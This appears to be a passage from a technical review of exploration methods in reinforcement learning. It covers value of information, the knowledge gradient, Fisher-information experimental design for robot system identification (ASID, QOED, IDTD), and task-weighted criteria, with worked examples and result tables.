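The table gives the average reward over ten runs in the first and second halves of learning. Each half lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and loop and 20,000 in the maze.

| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 1,519 / 1,611 | 186 / 198 | 105 / 161 |
| Boltzmann | 1,606 / 1,623 | 186 / 200 | 195 / 1,024 |
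| Interval estimation | 1,523 / 1,543 | 198 / 200 | 246 / 506 |
| IEQL+ | 2,344 / 2,557 | 264 / 293 | 269 / 253 |
| VPI with mixture updating | 1,697 / 2,417 | 326 / 340 | 818 / 1,100 |

IEQL+, by Meuleau and Bourgine, gives uncertain actions a bonus and passes the bonuses back from later states to earlier ones, so the agent will travel to reach a poorly known region. It beat VPI on the chain but did worse on the other two problems. In the maze, VPI's advantage was mainly that it learned faster. It collected four times as much reward as Boltzmann exploration in the first half, but only 7% more in the second.

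The loop results show the starvation problem. The better loop earns 400 per 1,000 steps, and the poorer one earns 200. VPI averaged 340 in the second half, with a standard deviation of 91.7, which is exactly what seven runs on the better loop and three on the poorer one would give. The other methods did worse, and Boltzmann exploration ended on the poorer loop in all ten runs. Dearden and colleagues tuned each method separately for each problem, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

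### Beliefs about the whole environment

An agent that learns only values has to repeat a sequence of steps many times before a reward at the end affects the estimates at the start. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) avoids this by giving the agent a belief about the environment. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state and each reward. These counts, together with a prior, define a probability distribution over possible Markov decision processes.

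To choose an action, the agent samples possible environments from this distribution and solves each one. Each solution gives a value for every action, so the sample approximates the belief about Q. Suppose an action has values 1, 2, 3, 3 and 11 in five sampled environments, while the best alternative has value 5 in all of them. The action's estimated value is the mean, 4. It beats the alternative only in the fifth environment, by 6, so its VPI is 6/5 = 1.2. Its score is 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, which is higher than the alternative's 5, so the agent tries it.

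Solving many sampled environments at every step takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, the agent can keep old samples and reweight them as evidence comes in, or it can update each sample by redrawing only the probabilities that the latest observation affects and then recomputing the values that depend on them.

Dearden and colleagues tested these variants on two small mazes, with 18 and 56 states, in which the reward was −10 for a trap and 1 for each flag. The baseline, prioritised sweeping, learns a single model and first updates the states whose values should change most. In the small maze, VPI beat prioritised sweeping except when the agent sampled very few environments. An agent that assigned a high probability to the trap being bad visited it a few times and then avoided it. In the larger maze, VPI was better early in learning. Full resampling performed best but took about ten times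 as much computation as repair, and reweighting failed to converge in some runs.

They considered the most challenging next step to be replacing the one-step estimate with the true value of information, which accounts for everything the agent might learn afterwards. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* later moved in this direction by using the agent's beliefs to decide which actions to simulate several moves ahead, and it improved on one-step VPI.

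### KG with a linear value function

Tables of values and sampled environments work only if there are few states. For larger problems, *Bayesian Active Learning with Basis Functions* (Ryzhov and Powell, 2011) combines KG with a linear value function, which estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of a few features.

Their method evaluates the situation just after the agent has acted, before chance has had its effect. For a battery that trades electricity, this is the new charge together with the current price. If φ is the list of features of that situation, its estimated value is θ·φ, where θ is the list of weights. Without exploration, the agent in state s would take the action a with the highest

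r(s, a) + γ θ·φ(s, a).

The agent does not know the right weights, so it keeps a Gaussian belief about them with mean θ and covariance matrix C. One step of learning goes as follows.

1. The agent takes action a, which leads to a situation with features φ. Chance then produces the next state s′.
2. The agent calculates the best score available in s′. This is the reading y = max over b of [r(s′, b) + γ θ·φ(s′, b)].
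3. The agent treats y as a noisy measurement of the value of φ, with error variance τ², and updates its belief:

new θ = θ + (y − θ·φ) Cφ / (τ² + φᵀCφ)

new C = C − CφφᵀC / (τ² + φᵀCφ).

The second formula is equivalent to adding φφᵀ/τ², the Fisher information one reading provides about the weights, to the inverse of C. The belief covariance is therefore the inverse of the sum of the prior precision and all the Fisher information gathered so far. Both KG and the Fisher-information criteria for such a model start from this matrix, but KG also takes into account which weights matter for the next decision.

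Before taking the action, the agent does not know y, but it can predict how far the weights will move:

new θ = θ + Z Cφ / √(τ² + φᵀCφ),

which is the correlated-belief formula from ranking and selection, with the same Z. Because all situations share the same weights, one reading changes the estimates of every situation at once.

In the next state s′, the updated score of each action b is a linear function of Z. Its intercept is the current score of b, and its slope is γ φ(s′, b)ᵀCφ / √(τ² + φᵀCφ). For a given s′, the KG of action a is the expected highest score in s′ after the update minus the highest current score in s′.

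Suppose the value of a battery is θ₀ + θ₁ × charge, where charge runs from 0 to 1. The agent's beliefs about the two weights are independent, with variances 1 and 4, and the error variance τ² is 4. If the battery is full after the agent's action, the reading moves the estimated value of a full battery by 1.67Z and that of an empty one by 0.33Z. If the battery is empty, the reading moves both estimates by 0.45Z. A change that is the same for all charges cannot affect decisions about how much to buy or sell, so the KG of emptying the battery is zero, although the reading still yields 0.11 nats of information.

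Filling the battery has a positive KG. Suppose that in the next state selling everything currently scores 1 more than holding it, and γ = 0.9. The reading changes the difference between the two scores by 0.9 × 1.33Z = 1.2Z, which may be enough to reverse the choice, so the KG is 1.2 f(−1/1.2) = 0.136.

The next state depends on chance, so the agent has to average the KG over all possible next states. An exact average is usually out of reach, and the agent instead simulates a number of next states and averages over those (the Monte Carlo method). There are two versions of the rule:

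- **Online KG** takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + γ θ·φ(s, a) + γ × average KG.
- **Offline KG** takes the action with the highest average KG and ignores reward.

The online rule for bandits multiplied KG by H, the discounted number of later choices. The rule here doesn't need that factor because the values it compares are already totals of future reward. However, its KG counts only the improvement in the next decision, so a reading that would improve only decisions further along the route has a KG of zero.

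### The energy-storage experiment

Ryzhov and Powell tested both rules on a simulated battery used to buy and sell electricity at a fluctuating market price. They measured how much money each method's final policy would earn after learning stopped, and how much the method earned during learning.

| Method | Policy learned | Money earned while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Offline KG | 1,136 | −342 |
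| Online KG | 871 | 45 (standard error 28) |
| ε-greedy (5% random actions) | −476 | −329 |

Offline KG found the best policy but lost money while learning. This is expected, because it chooses each trade only for the information it will gain and would buy at a high price if that information were useful. The ε-greedy agent lost about as much during learning because it tries to make money on 95% of its trades but relies on estimates that are badly wrong. Its final policy was worse than never trading, which would have scored zero.

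Online KG roughly broke even during learning, earning 387 more than offline KG, but its final policy was worth 265 less. Offline KG is better if the agent can practise in a simulator, and online KG is better if it has to learn with real money.

The difference from ε-greedy is large, but it was measured on a single problem, and Ryzhov and Powell tuned the prior beliefs. Their method also assumes that each reading is unbiased and independent of the earlier ones, which they call unrealistic. Every reading contains the agent's own current estimate, so an error in the weights biases many readings in the same direction, and the calculated uncertainty can shrink even while the estimates remain wrong.

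### Larger problems and a proof

Ryzhov, Mes and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration for Approximate Dynamic Programming*, extended the method and proved that an agent following offline KG visits every state infinitely often. Approximate dynamic programming is the operations research term for this kind of learning. The proof requires that the agent's beliefs about different states be correlated and that the agent be able to reach every state from any other.

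The argument extends the one for ranking and selection, where a neglected option eventually has the highest KG. Here the agent must also be able to reach the states it has neglected. At least one action in a state it still visits can lead to a neglected state. The KG of that action stays above zero while the KG of actions that lead only to familiar states shrinks to zero, so the agent eventually takes that action again.

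So offline KG cannot get stuck the way VPI can. But uniform random exploration also visits every state infinitely often in such problems, so the theorem does not show that KG learns faster than random exploration. It also does not show that the estimates become correct, because in the belief model each visit reduces the uncertainty by an amount that does not depend on the observed value.

Ryzhov and colleagues also removed the need to tune the noise variance by letting the agent learn it along with the values. This makes large changes in the estimates more likely, so the agent explores more, and it adds almost no computation.

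The test problems were bigger than the earlier ones. They included trading on the electricity market with a battery, managing a battery charged by a wind farm, choosing which loads a truck carries, and deciding which loads a freight company ships together. The truck problem has 5,376 states, one for each combination of 256 locations, seven days of the week and three types of trailer. To learn about many states from one visit, the agent estimated values at seven levels of detail, from all 5,376 states down to a single average, and combined the estimates, giving more weight to levels with less uncertainty and less bias.

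Ryzhov and colleagues compared KG with ε-greedy and with a version of VPI adapted to correlated beliefs. On the first battery problem they also tested R-max, which treats rarely visited states as extremely valuable, and E3, which tries the least-used actions in such states. Both methods count visits to individual states, so they did not extend to the larger problems. KG was highly competitive with the other strategies but needed more computation. On the freight problem, KG with a simple set of features beat the other methods even when they used a richer set. With the richer set, KG required a lot of computation.

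### Balancing a pole

*Aggregation-Based Learning in the Inverted Pendulum Problem*, by van den Berg, working with Powell at Princeton, applies the same combination of KG and several levels of detail to a standard control task. The agent must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds, and it fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. Each method had 100 runs, each lasting 50,000 steps, or 1,000 simulated seconds.

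| Method | Discounted score | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| KG | −648 | 97 |
| ε-greedy, with ε falling over time | −941 | 127 |
| Constant 1% random actions | −993 | 153 |

Van den Berg tuned both random baselines. They made similar numbers of random pushes, averaging about 620 and 500 per run, but the ε-greedy agent made most of its pushes early. KG reduced failures by a further 23%.

The pole-balancing task violates KG's assumption that each visit to a state brings immediate information, because the agent receives a signal only when it fails. It then penalizes every state on the way to the failure, with the largest penalties for the last few. An agent that applied KG literally would drop the pole on purpose, since failing is the only way to learn anything. Van den Berg ignored the delay, arguing that the runs were short and the discount factor was close to 1. This shortcut might not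 work in tasks where a signal takes much longer to arrive.

All three methods were also far from the best results on this task. KG still failed about once every ten seconds on average. Van den Berg reports that a neural network in 1983 balanced the pole for more than 30 minutes after fewer than 100 failures. The experiment measured early learning, so it doesn't show how well the methods perform in the long run.

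### Choosing among whole policies

KG is simpler when each trial is a complete attempt at the task. The state changes within an episode but resets afterwards, so choosing what to run in each episode is a bandit problem. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015), an agent has a library of policies learned on earlier tasks and picks one for each of a limited number of episodes on a new task. It has a belief about which earlier task the new one resembles, so it learns something about every policy by running one. It scores each policy with the online KG rule for bandits.

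Rosman and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that searches for poachers in 68 places. A visit gives a strong signal if a poacher is nearby, and visits to four hilltops give weaker signals about larger areas. KG found the right policy in about 15 episodes, while trying every policy would take 68. An ε-greedy agent with 30% random choices didn't converge within 50 episodes. An expected-improvement rule, which favoured the policies most likely to beat the current best estimate, was faster than KG.

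This comparison is weak evidence about KG itself, because the published formula has a flaw. The formula averages the agent's future beliefs over possible signals and then picks the best policy for that average belief. By Bayes' rule, the average future belief equals the present belief, so the formula gives every policy a KG of zero. A correct calculation picks the best policy for each possible signal and then averages the resulting values. The simulated agent did not behave as if its KG were always zero, so the program must have calculated something else.

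### Learning on graphs

A graph, a network of places joined by links, is one of the simplest settings in which location matters. Ryzhov and Powell applied KG to graphs in *Information Collection on a Graph* (2011). Their agent must find the best route through a network and can measure individual links before it sets off. A route's total is the sum over its links, so by measuring one link the agent learns about every route that uses it. If all the good routes cross the same bridge, measuring the delay there has no value, however uncertain the delay is.

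In *Bayesian Graph Traversal*, Caballero, Jenkins and colleagues (2025) studied a traveller who learns only by travelling. Each link has an unknown cost, and the first visit to each place gives an unknown reward. The researchers proved that the problem is NP-hard even when the traveller knows all costs and rewards, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Computing the exact value of information would require solving many such problems for each decision.

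They didn't test KG, but they compared four other rules whose results are relevant to it. The first takes the step with the best immediate expected gain, and the second adds an uncertainty bonus to that gain. The third plans a path several steps ahead and also rewards uncertainty along the way. The fourth plans a long walk as if the current estimates were true, with no bonus for exploring, and replans after each step.

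In a five-place example, the best possible walk earned 219.6. The two rules that looked one step ahead earned 175 and 177, and the two that planned further both earned about 215. On the best walk, the traveller visited one place and went back along the same link before moving on. Going back brings no reward and no information, so a one-step rule would never choose it. The knowledge gradient with a one-step horizon would have the same problem.

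Caballero and colleagues then generated 30 random networks for each of nine combinations of size and density. The table shows the range of average improvement over the immediate-gain rule, using the best settings they found for each method.

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus, one step ahead | −17% | 27% |
| Several steps ahead, with uncertainty bonus | 16% | 53% |
| Long walk based on current estimates | 21% | 100% |

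The one-step bonus did worse than no exploration in three of the nine cases. Planning a long walk was the best method in six, although it included nothing to encourage learning. Planning further ahead did not always help. In a simulated police-drone search of a compound with three buildings, the path-planning rule earned 136 when it looked four steps ahead but 42 when it looked five steps ahead, compared with 127 for the immediate-gain rule.

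## How does Fisher information tell an agent where to explore?

The one-step knowledge gradient gives no value to a walk that yields useful information only at the end. Fisher information can score a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy, by adding up the information from each step. An agent can therefore compare complete policies by how much they would reveal about the environment, even if a policy begins with many steps that reveal nothing.

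### The information in one trajectory

Suppose the next state depends on the current state, the action and some unknown parameters θ, such as masses and friction coefficients. Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory τ is a product:

p(τ | θ, π) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, θ) × π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁, θ) × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which one then differentiates with respect to θ. The distribution of starting states does not contain θ. Neither does the policy, because the agent chooses its actions from what it observes and cannot observe the friction itself. The derivatives of these terms are zero, which leaves

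∇ log p(τ | θ, π) = Σ ∇ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ).

The Fisher information is the average of this sum multiplied by its own transpose. Products of terms from two different steps average to zero, because the later term has mean zero whatever happened before it. The information in a trajectory is therefore the sum of the information in its steps. The policy strongly affects this total because it determines which states and actions the average runs over.

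Memmel and colleagues simplify this further by assuming that the next state equals a predicted state f(s, a; θ) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The log-probability of a step is then −|s′ − f|²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Let J be the table of derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to each parameter. Averaging over the noise gives

I(θ, π) = (1/σ²) × E[ Σ JᵀJ ].

The Fisher information is the summed squared sensitivity of the next state to the parameters, divided by the noise variance. An agent should therefore explore where a small change in the parameters would change the next state noticeably relative to the noise.

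For example, suppose a robot pushes a puck across a film of oil that slows it in proportion to its speed. After each step, the new velocity is v + push − θv + noise, where θ is the unknown friction and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The derivative of the expected new velocity with respect to θ is −v, so each step adds v²/σ² of Fisher information about θ. With σ = 0.1, ten steps at a speed of 2 give 10 × 4/0.01 = 4,000, and by the Cramér-Rao bound the standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/√4,000 = 0.016. Ten steps at a speed of 0.5 give only 250, for a standard error of at least 0.063. The robot would need 160 steps at the slower speed to get as much information as it gets from ten at the faster speed.

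Dry friction, by contrast, reduces the puck's speed by the same amount at every step, however fast the puck is moving, so every step of sliding is equally informative. A hard push is more informative only because the puck slides for longer.

### From a matrix to a single score

With several unknown parameters, one policy may reveal more about mass and another more about friction. The agent needs a rule for turning each matrix into one number. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the letter names of the usual rules to the statistician Jack Kiefer in 1958. Four of them matter here:

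- T-optimality maximises the trace, which is the sum of the information on each parameter.
- D-optimality maximises the determinant. This gives the smallest confidence ellipsoid, the region of parameter values that fit the data.
- A-optimality minimises the trace of the inverse, which is the sum of the variances in the Cramér-Rao bound.
- E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which is the information on the least-known combination of parameters. As *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains, this shortens the longest axis of the ellipsoid.

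The rules can disagree completely. Suppose four policies provide the following information about mass and friction, with no overlap between the two.

| Policy | Mass | Friction | Trace | Determinant | Trace of inverse | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 1 | 401 | 400 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Q | 100 | 5 | 105 | 500 | 0.21 | 5 |
| R | 30 | 8 | 38 | 240 | 0.16 | 8 |
| S | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 | 0.22 | 9 |

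The trace selects P, the determinant selects Q, the trace of the inverse selects R, and the smallest eigenvalue selects S. Tarek (2026) notes in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* that all four rules belong to a family Kiefer described in 1974. Each is a kind of average of the eigenvalues: the arithmetic mean for the trace, the geometric mean for the determinant, the harmonic mean for the trace of the inverse, and the minimum for the smallest-eigenvalue rule (E-optimality). Each rule in this list gives more weight to the worst-known direction than the one before it. Tarek also warns that "T-optimality", the name of the trace rule, is also used for an unrelated criterion for deciding between rival models.

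The choice of units affects every rule except D-optimality. If friction were measured in units a tenth as large, its value would be ten times greater and its information 100 times smaller. The trace of the inverse would then select S instead of R. D-optimality would still select Q, because all the determinants would shrink by the same factor. D-optimality is also directly linked to information gain, which for Gaussian beliefs is half the logarithm of the prior covariance determinant divided by the posterior covariance determinant.

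In practice the effects of different parameters usually overlap. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses an object pushed by a force u and slowed by damping. Its position changes at each step by θu − φv plus noise of variance σ², where v is velocity, θ measures how readily the object responds to force and φ is the damping. The Fisher information on θ is Σu²/σ², the information on φ is Σv²/σ², and the off-diagonal entry is −Σuv/σ². Under a steady push, u and v stay almost proportional, so raising θ and φ together hardly changes the motion.

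Suppose the steady push gives 100 for each parameter and −99 off the diagonal. If the agent already knew φ, it could estimate θ with a standard error of 0.1. Since it has to estimate both, the information left for θ is only

100 − 99²/100 = 1.99,

and the standard error is at least 0.71. Statisticians call this remainder the Schur complement. A robot that alternated between pushing hard at low speed and coasting at high speed might get 60 for each parameter and zero off the diagonal, with standard errors of 0.13. The steady push has the higher trace, 200 against 120, although it is much the worse experiment. The other three rules all select the alternating one.

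Shin and colleagues simulated both kinds of push. In each case, the fitted model matched the data it was fitted to almost down to the noise level. But after the steady push, the parameter estimates were still badly wrong, and the model predicted new trajectories poorly. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a robot has found the right parameters.

### Three matrices with the same name

The matrix above concerns the parameters of the environment. Two other Fisher matrices appear in reinforcement learning, and they have different uses.

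One Fisher information matrix arises in value estimation. If the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of features, the matrix for the unknown weights is Σφφᵀ/σ² over the visited states, where φ is the list of features. The linear knowledge-gradient method uses the same matrix. The matrix does not depend on the weights, so the agent can compute it before collecting any data. In the battery example, where the features are a constant and the charge, visiting only full batteries would give a determinant of zero because the agent could not separate the two weights. For such regressions, Huan and colleagues cite Kiefer and Wolfowitz's (1960) theorem that, if the agent can divide its visits among states in any proportions, the D-optimal division also minimises the largest variance of any prediction.

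The other matrix is for the policy, and its entries come from the derivatives of log π(a | s) with respect to the policy's parameters, the terms that dropped out above. The agent already knows these parameters, so it has nothing to estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Kakade (2001) with using the matrix to correct the direction of learning. The "natural" policy gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the matrix, so that the size of an update reflects the change in the agent's behaviour rather than in its parameters.

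Only the environment and value matrices measure what the agent can learn about the world. For example, suppose a policy chooses between pushing left and right, and its one parameter is the log-odds of pushing left. If p is the probability of pushing left, the policy's Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when p = 0.9. These values are the same whether the push hits the puck or misses it, but a miss gives no information about friction. In language models trained by reinforcement learning, the model is itself the policy, so the policy matrix is the one readily available.

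### Exploring in simulation first

Memmel and colleagues' ASID method uses the environment matrix in a working procedure for robot arms. It assumes a simulator with the right structure but unknown parameters.

1. In simulation, the robot learns an exploration policy that makes the trace of the inverse Fisher matrix as small as possible. The true parameters are unknown, so the method averages this score over a range of guesses. Where the simulator provides no derivatives, it runs the same step with slightly different parameters and compares the results.
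2. The real robot runs the exploration policy, usually for a single episode.
3. An optimiser replays the recorded actions in the simulator and adjusts the parameters until the simulated trajectory matches the real one.
4. The robot learns the task in the adjusted simulator, then performs it in the real world without further training.

The resulting exploration was sensible. To find a rod's centre of mass, the simulated arm pushed it near both ends and watched it turn. On a surface with three patches of different friction, the arm hit a golf ball into all three. An earlier method by Kumar and colleagues (2019), which rewards the arm when a neural network can infer the parameters, left the ball near where it started. With a laptop that might or might not have a working hinge, the arm touched the laptop 80% of the time, compared with 20% for naive baselines.

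Memmel and colleagues also placed one ball of unknown friction among three distracting balls. A rival method called MAX, which seeks states where several learned models disagree, went to the distractors because their movements were new. The Fisher policy went to the ball of unknown friction, which it could do because the researchers had listed that friction as the unknown parameter.

They then compared complete pipelines on two simulated tasks: placing a rod so it balances on a ledge, and striking a ball to a goal. The table gives the rod's tilt after placement (lower is better) for three positions of its mass, and the percentage of successful strikes. The domain-randomisation baseline skips exploration and trains one policy across many simulated parameter values.

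| Method | Tilt, mass on left | Tilt, middle | Tilt, right | Successful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 12.4 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 10.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 13.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 | 9.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 26.7 | 13.1 | 1.1 | 8.8% |
| Fisher exploration, learned estimator | 17.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 11.0% |
| ASID | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 28.0% |

ASID nearly solved the rod task. On the ball task, its success rate was almost three times that of random exploration, but it still missed 72% of the time. The method in the fourth row also used Fisher exploration, but it estimated the parameters with a trained neural network instead of fitting the simulator. It did no better overall than random exploration, which shows that good data were not enough without a good way of fitting them.

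On a real robot arm, ASID balanced the rod in 6 of 9 attempts and domain randomisation in none. ASID had most trouble when the rod's centre of mass was near the middle, where different parameters produced similar motion. In a small version of shuffleboard, where the arm shoots a puck into a target zone, ASID succeeded 7 times out of 10 and domain randomisation 3 times. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time. The real-robot tests had no random-exploration baseline, so they show the benefit of exploring and fitting a simulator, but not of using Fisher information in particular.

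Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the same criterion to walking robots in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, with a method called SPI-Active. A legged robot that learns to explore freely can move erratically, so they kept a trained walking policy and optimised only the commands it received, such as speed and gait. They also replaced the averaging over guesses with two rounds of data. The first round used hand-designed motions to estimate the robot's parameters roughly, and the optimiser used that estimate to design informative commands for the second. They report 42–63% improvements over their baselines on tasks such as precise jumps and weaving between poles.

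### Leaving out what the data cannot reveal

ASID works with a short list of parameters chosen by an expert. A simulated humanoid can have more than a hundred parameters, and most of the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix may be close to zero. The trace of the inverse is then very large whatever the robot does, because the parameters it cannot learn dominate the sum.

*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Quasi-Optimal Experimental Design (QOED), which automatically selects the parameters that can be learned. The robot estimates the parameters from its data so far, computes the Fisher matrix at that estimate, and keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are above a threshold. Each direction is a combination of parameters, so a greedy search picks individual parameters that contribute strongly to those directions, skipping any that plays nearly the same role as one already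 picked.

QOED scores a policy by the trace of the Schur complement, which measures the information on the selected parameters that remains after allowing for uncertainty about the others, called nuisance parameters. In the steady-push example, the eigenvalues are 199 and 1. QOED's threshold there is 1% of the largest eigenvalue, or 1.99, so it keeps one direction and one parameter. The steady push would score 100 without the correction for uncertainty about the other parameter, but it scores 1.99 with it. The alternating push passes the threshold in both directions and scores 120.

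Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee relative to the full trace over all parameters, which they treat as the ideal objective. If k denotes the selected parameters and n the nuisance ones, then

trace achieved by QOED ≥ (1 − β)/(1 + η) × best possible trace.

Here η is the largest ratio, over all policies, of the information on n to the information on k, and β is the largest squared correlation between the two groups' effects on the data. The result follows because the nuisance correction removes at most a fraction β of the information on k, which is at least 1/(1 + η) of the total. The factors calculated from recorded data were about 0.72 for both a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid, and 0.84 to 0.998 for a robot arm, a wheeled vehicle and a robot hand.

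This guarantee does little to explain why QOED should work well. It concerns the total trace, which can be high for a poor experiment, and it does not bound estimation errors. Without the correction, the same argument gives a factor of 1/(1 + η), which is at least as good, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the corrected score. Yu and colleagues show that the uncorrected score has no universal guarantee, but in their counterexample η is very large and QOED's factor is close to zero.

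The case for QOED is therefore mainly experimental. In simulations of four robots, Yu and colleagues found that the fitted model's error in predicting the robot's movements was 35.23% lower with QOED than with the full trace, and 21.98% lower than with the selected parameters but no nuisance correction. Neither percentage is a comparison with random exploration or a measure of success at a task. The gains varied between robots. On the four-legged robot at the lowest noise level, the errors were 29 for QOED, 60 without the correction and 119 for the full trace, while on the wheeled vehicle all three were about 1.

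The parameter estimates themselves were hardly better on the four-legged robot, with errors of about 848 for all three methods in that test. Yu and colleagues explain that a few parameters account for much of the prediction error. For the humanoid, QOED selected 16 of 119 parameters, and these accounted for 53% of the prediction error.

On a real robot arm that had to identify three cubes by touch and then balance a stack of them, QOED succeeded 89% of the time, against 17% without the correction and 8% with the full trace. The description implies 18 trials per method, which could not produce a rate of 8%, so the exact rates need some caution. On a real wheeled robot, the full-trace method spent 89.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction, which were easy to learn, compared with 52.5% under QOED. That left QOED more time to diagnose a broken wheel and the drag of a loaded cart.

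Shin and colleagues later tested several criteria with the same fitting procedure. Their own method, IDTD, computes a Schur complement for every parameter, reduces the credit given for vigorous movement alone, and scores each parameter on the part of the trajectory that isolates it best. The table gives the average parameter error as a percentage of the range searched. The baseline uses ordinary movement commands without optimisation.

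| Robot | Parameters | Ordinary commands | Trace of inverse (SPI-Active) | Smallest eigenvalue | QOED | IDTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, four-legged | 50 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 36.7 | 7.3 |
| G1, humanoid | 68 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Crazyflie, drone | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

On the humanoid, every criterion at least halved the error obtained with ordinary commands. On the four-legged robot, QOED more than tripled that error, mostly because it estimated the joints' damping gains very poorly. The test is somewhat unfair to QOED, because the score counts all parameters and QOED deliberately neglects some. Even so, no older criterion beat ordinary commands on all three robots. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, fitting the simulator to data from ordinary commands reduced the simulator's prediction error by 11.9%, compared with 10.0% for SPI-Active and 14.4% for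 IDTD.

Shin and colleagues also trained walking policies for the four-legged robot in the fitted simulators. A policy from the unfitted simulator fell in 22.4% of runs. The rate was 2.6% after fitting to ordinary commands, 1.8% with SPI-Active and 0.7% with IDTD. Most of the reduction came from fitting the simulator at all, and the choice of exploration criterion made a smaller difference.

### Limits of the matrix

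The environment matrix depends on the parameters the agent is trying to learn. Designing an experiment around a single best guess of those parameters is called local design and goes back to Chernoff (1953). Huan and colleagues describe how to rely less on the guess by repeating the design as estimates improve, preparing for the worst case, or averaging over a prior. SPI-Active takes the first approach and ASID the third. Averaging the trace of the inverse gives most weight to parameter values under which the policy yields the least information. If a policy yields information of 4,000 under one guess and 4 under another, and both are equally likely, the average inverse is about 0.125, and nearly all of it comes from the second guess.

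Errors in the guessed parameter values may matter less than errors in the form of the model. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) cites results on drug-dose experiments in which local designs were moderately robust to wrong parameter values but highly sensitive to the wrong form of equation. A simulator that leaves out a physical effect has the wrong form of equation, and the Fisher matrix does not reveal this error.

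The matrix is also local in a mathematical sense, because derivatives describe only small changes. Suppose a sensor measures how far a rod's centre of mass is from the middle, to within a millimetre, but not on which side. The Fisher information is high, yet the estimate may be on the wrong side. A similar problem arises before contact. An arm that misses a ball by a centimetre learns nothing about the ball's friction, just like one that misses by a metre, so the score doesn't help a learning algorithm move the arm closer.

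Finally, the Fisher matrix does not show whether a parameter matters for the task. QOED selects parameters that can be estimated from the data, which may not be the ones the robot needs. If ASID's list of unknowns had included the friction of the distracting balls, the arm could have gained information by hitting them too. L-optimality minimises the trace of the inverse Fisher matrix multiplied by a weight matrix, so that errors in important parameters count for more, but someone has to supply the weights.

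## How can Fisher information be weighted by what matters for the task?

L-optimality needs a weight for each kind of parameter error, and these weights can come from the task. If the agent knows the cost it will later have to minimise, it can calculate how much an error in each parameter would add to that cost, and explore to reduce the errors that would add the most. The matrix of these sensitivities is the task Hessian. The setting is pure exploration, in which the agent experiments for a fixed number of episodes and then commits to a controller (another name for a policy).

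### From parameter errors to excess cost

Let J(K, θ) be the expected cost of running controller K in a system with parameters θ, and let K(θ) be the best controller for that system. The agent doesn't know θ. It fits an estimate θ̂ to its data and runs K(θ̂), the controller that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Control engineers call this rule certainty equivalence. The excess cost is

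J(K(θ̂), θ) − J(K(θ), θ).

This difference is never negative, and it is zero when the estimate is correct. As a function of θ̂ it therefore has a minimum at θ, where its slope is zero, so its Taylor expansion starts with the quadratic term:

excess cost ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ).

Here H is the task Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J(K(θ̂), θ) with respect to θ̂, evaluated at the true parameters θ. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) call it the model-task Hessian in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*. The remaining terms shrink as the cube of the error, so the approximation is accurate when θ̂ is close to θ.

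For example, suppose a robot must bring an object from rest to a speed of 1 with a single push u. The push produces a speed of θu, where θ measures how readily the object responds to force, and the cost is the square of the error in speed. Given an estimate θ̂, the robot pushes with force 1/θ̂, so the object reaches a speed of θ/θ̂ and the excess cost is (θ/θ̂ − 1)². The second derivative with respect to θ̂ at θ̂ = θ is 2/θ², which is 8 if θ = 0.5. For an estimate of 0.55, the formula gives an excess cost of ½ × 8 × 0.05² = 0.010, and the exact value is 0.008. The object's damping has a weight of zero because it doesn't affect an object at rest, but it would matter if the robot had to push again while the object was moving.

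Let F be the Fisher information from one episode. After N episodes, the maximum-likelihood estimate has errors that average about zero, with a covariance matrix close to F⁻¹/N. Averaging the quadratic formula over these errors gives

expected excess cost ≈ tr(H F⁻¹) / (2N),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. LQG stands for linear quadratic Gaussian, a standard control problem in which noisy sensors may show only part of the state.

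The agent should therefore explore with the policy that makes tr(H F⁻¹) smallest. If all the weights are equal, this is A-optimality. Inverting F accounts for any overlap between parameters, so the criterion needs no separate correction for nuisance parameters. In the earlier comparison of pushes, a steady push left 1.99 units of information about θ after allowing for uncertainty about the damping, while an alternating push left 60. If the weights are 8 for θ and zero for the damping, the expected excess cost after 100 episodes is 0.020 with the steady push and 0.0007 with the alternating push.

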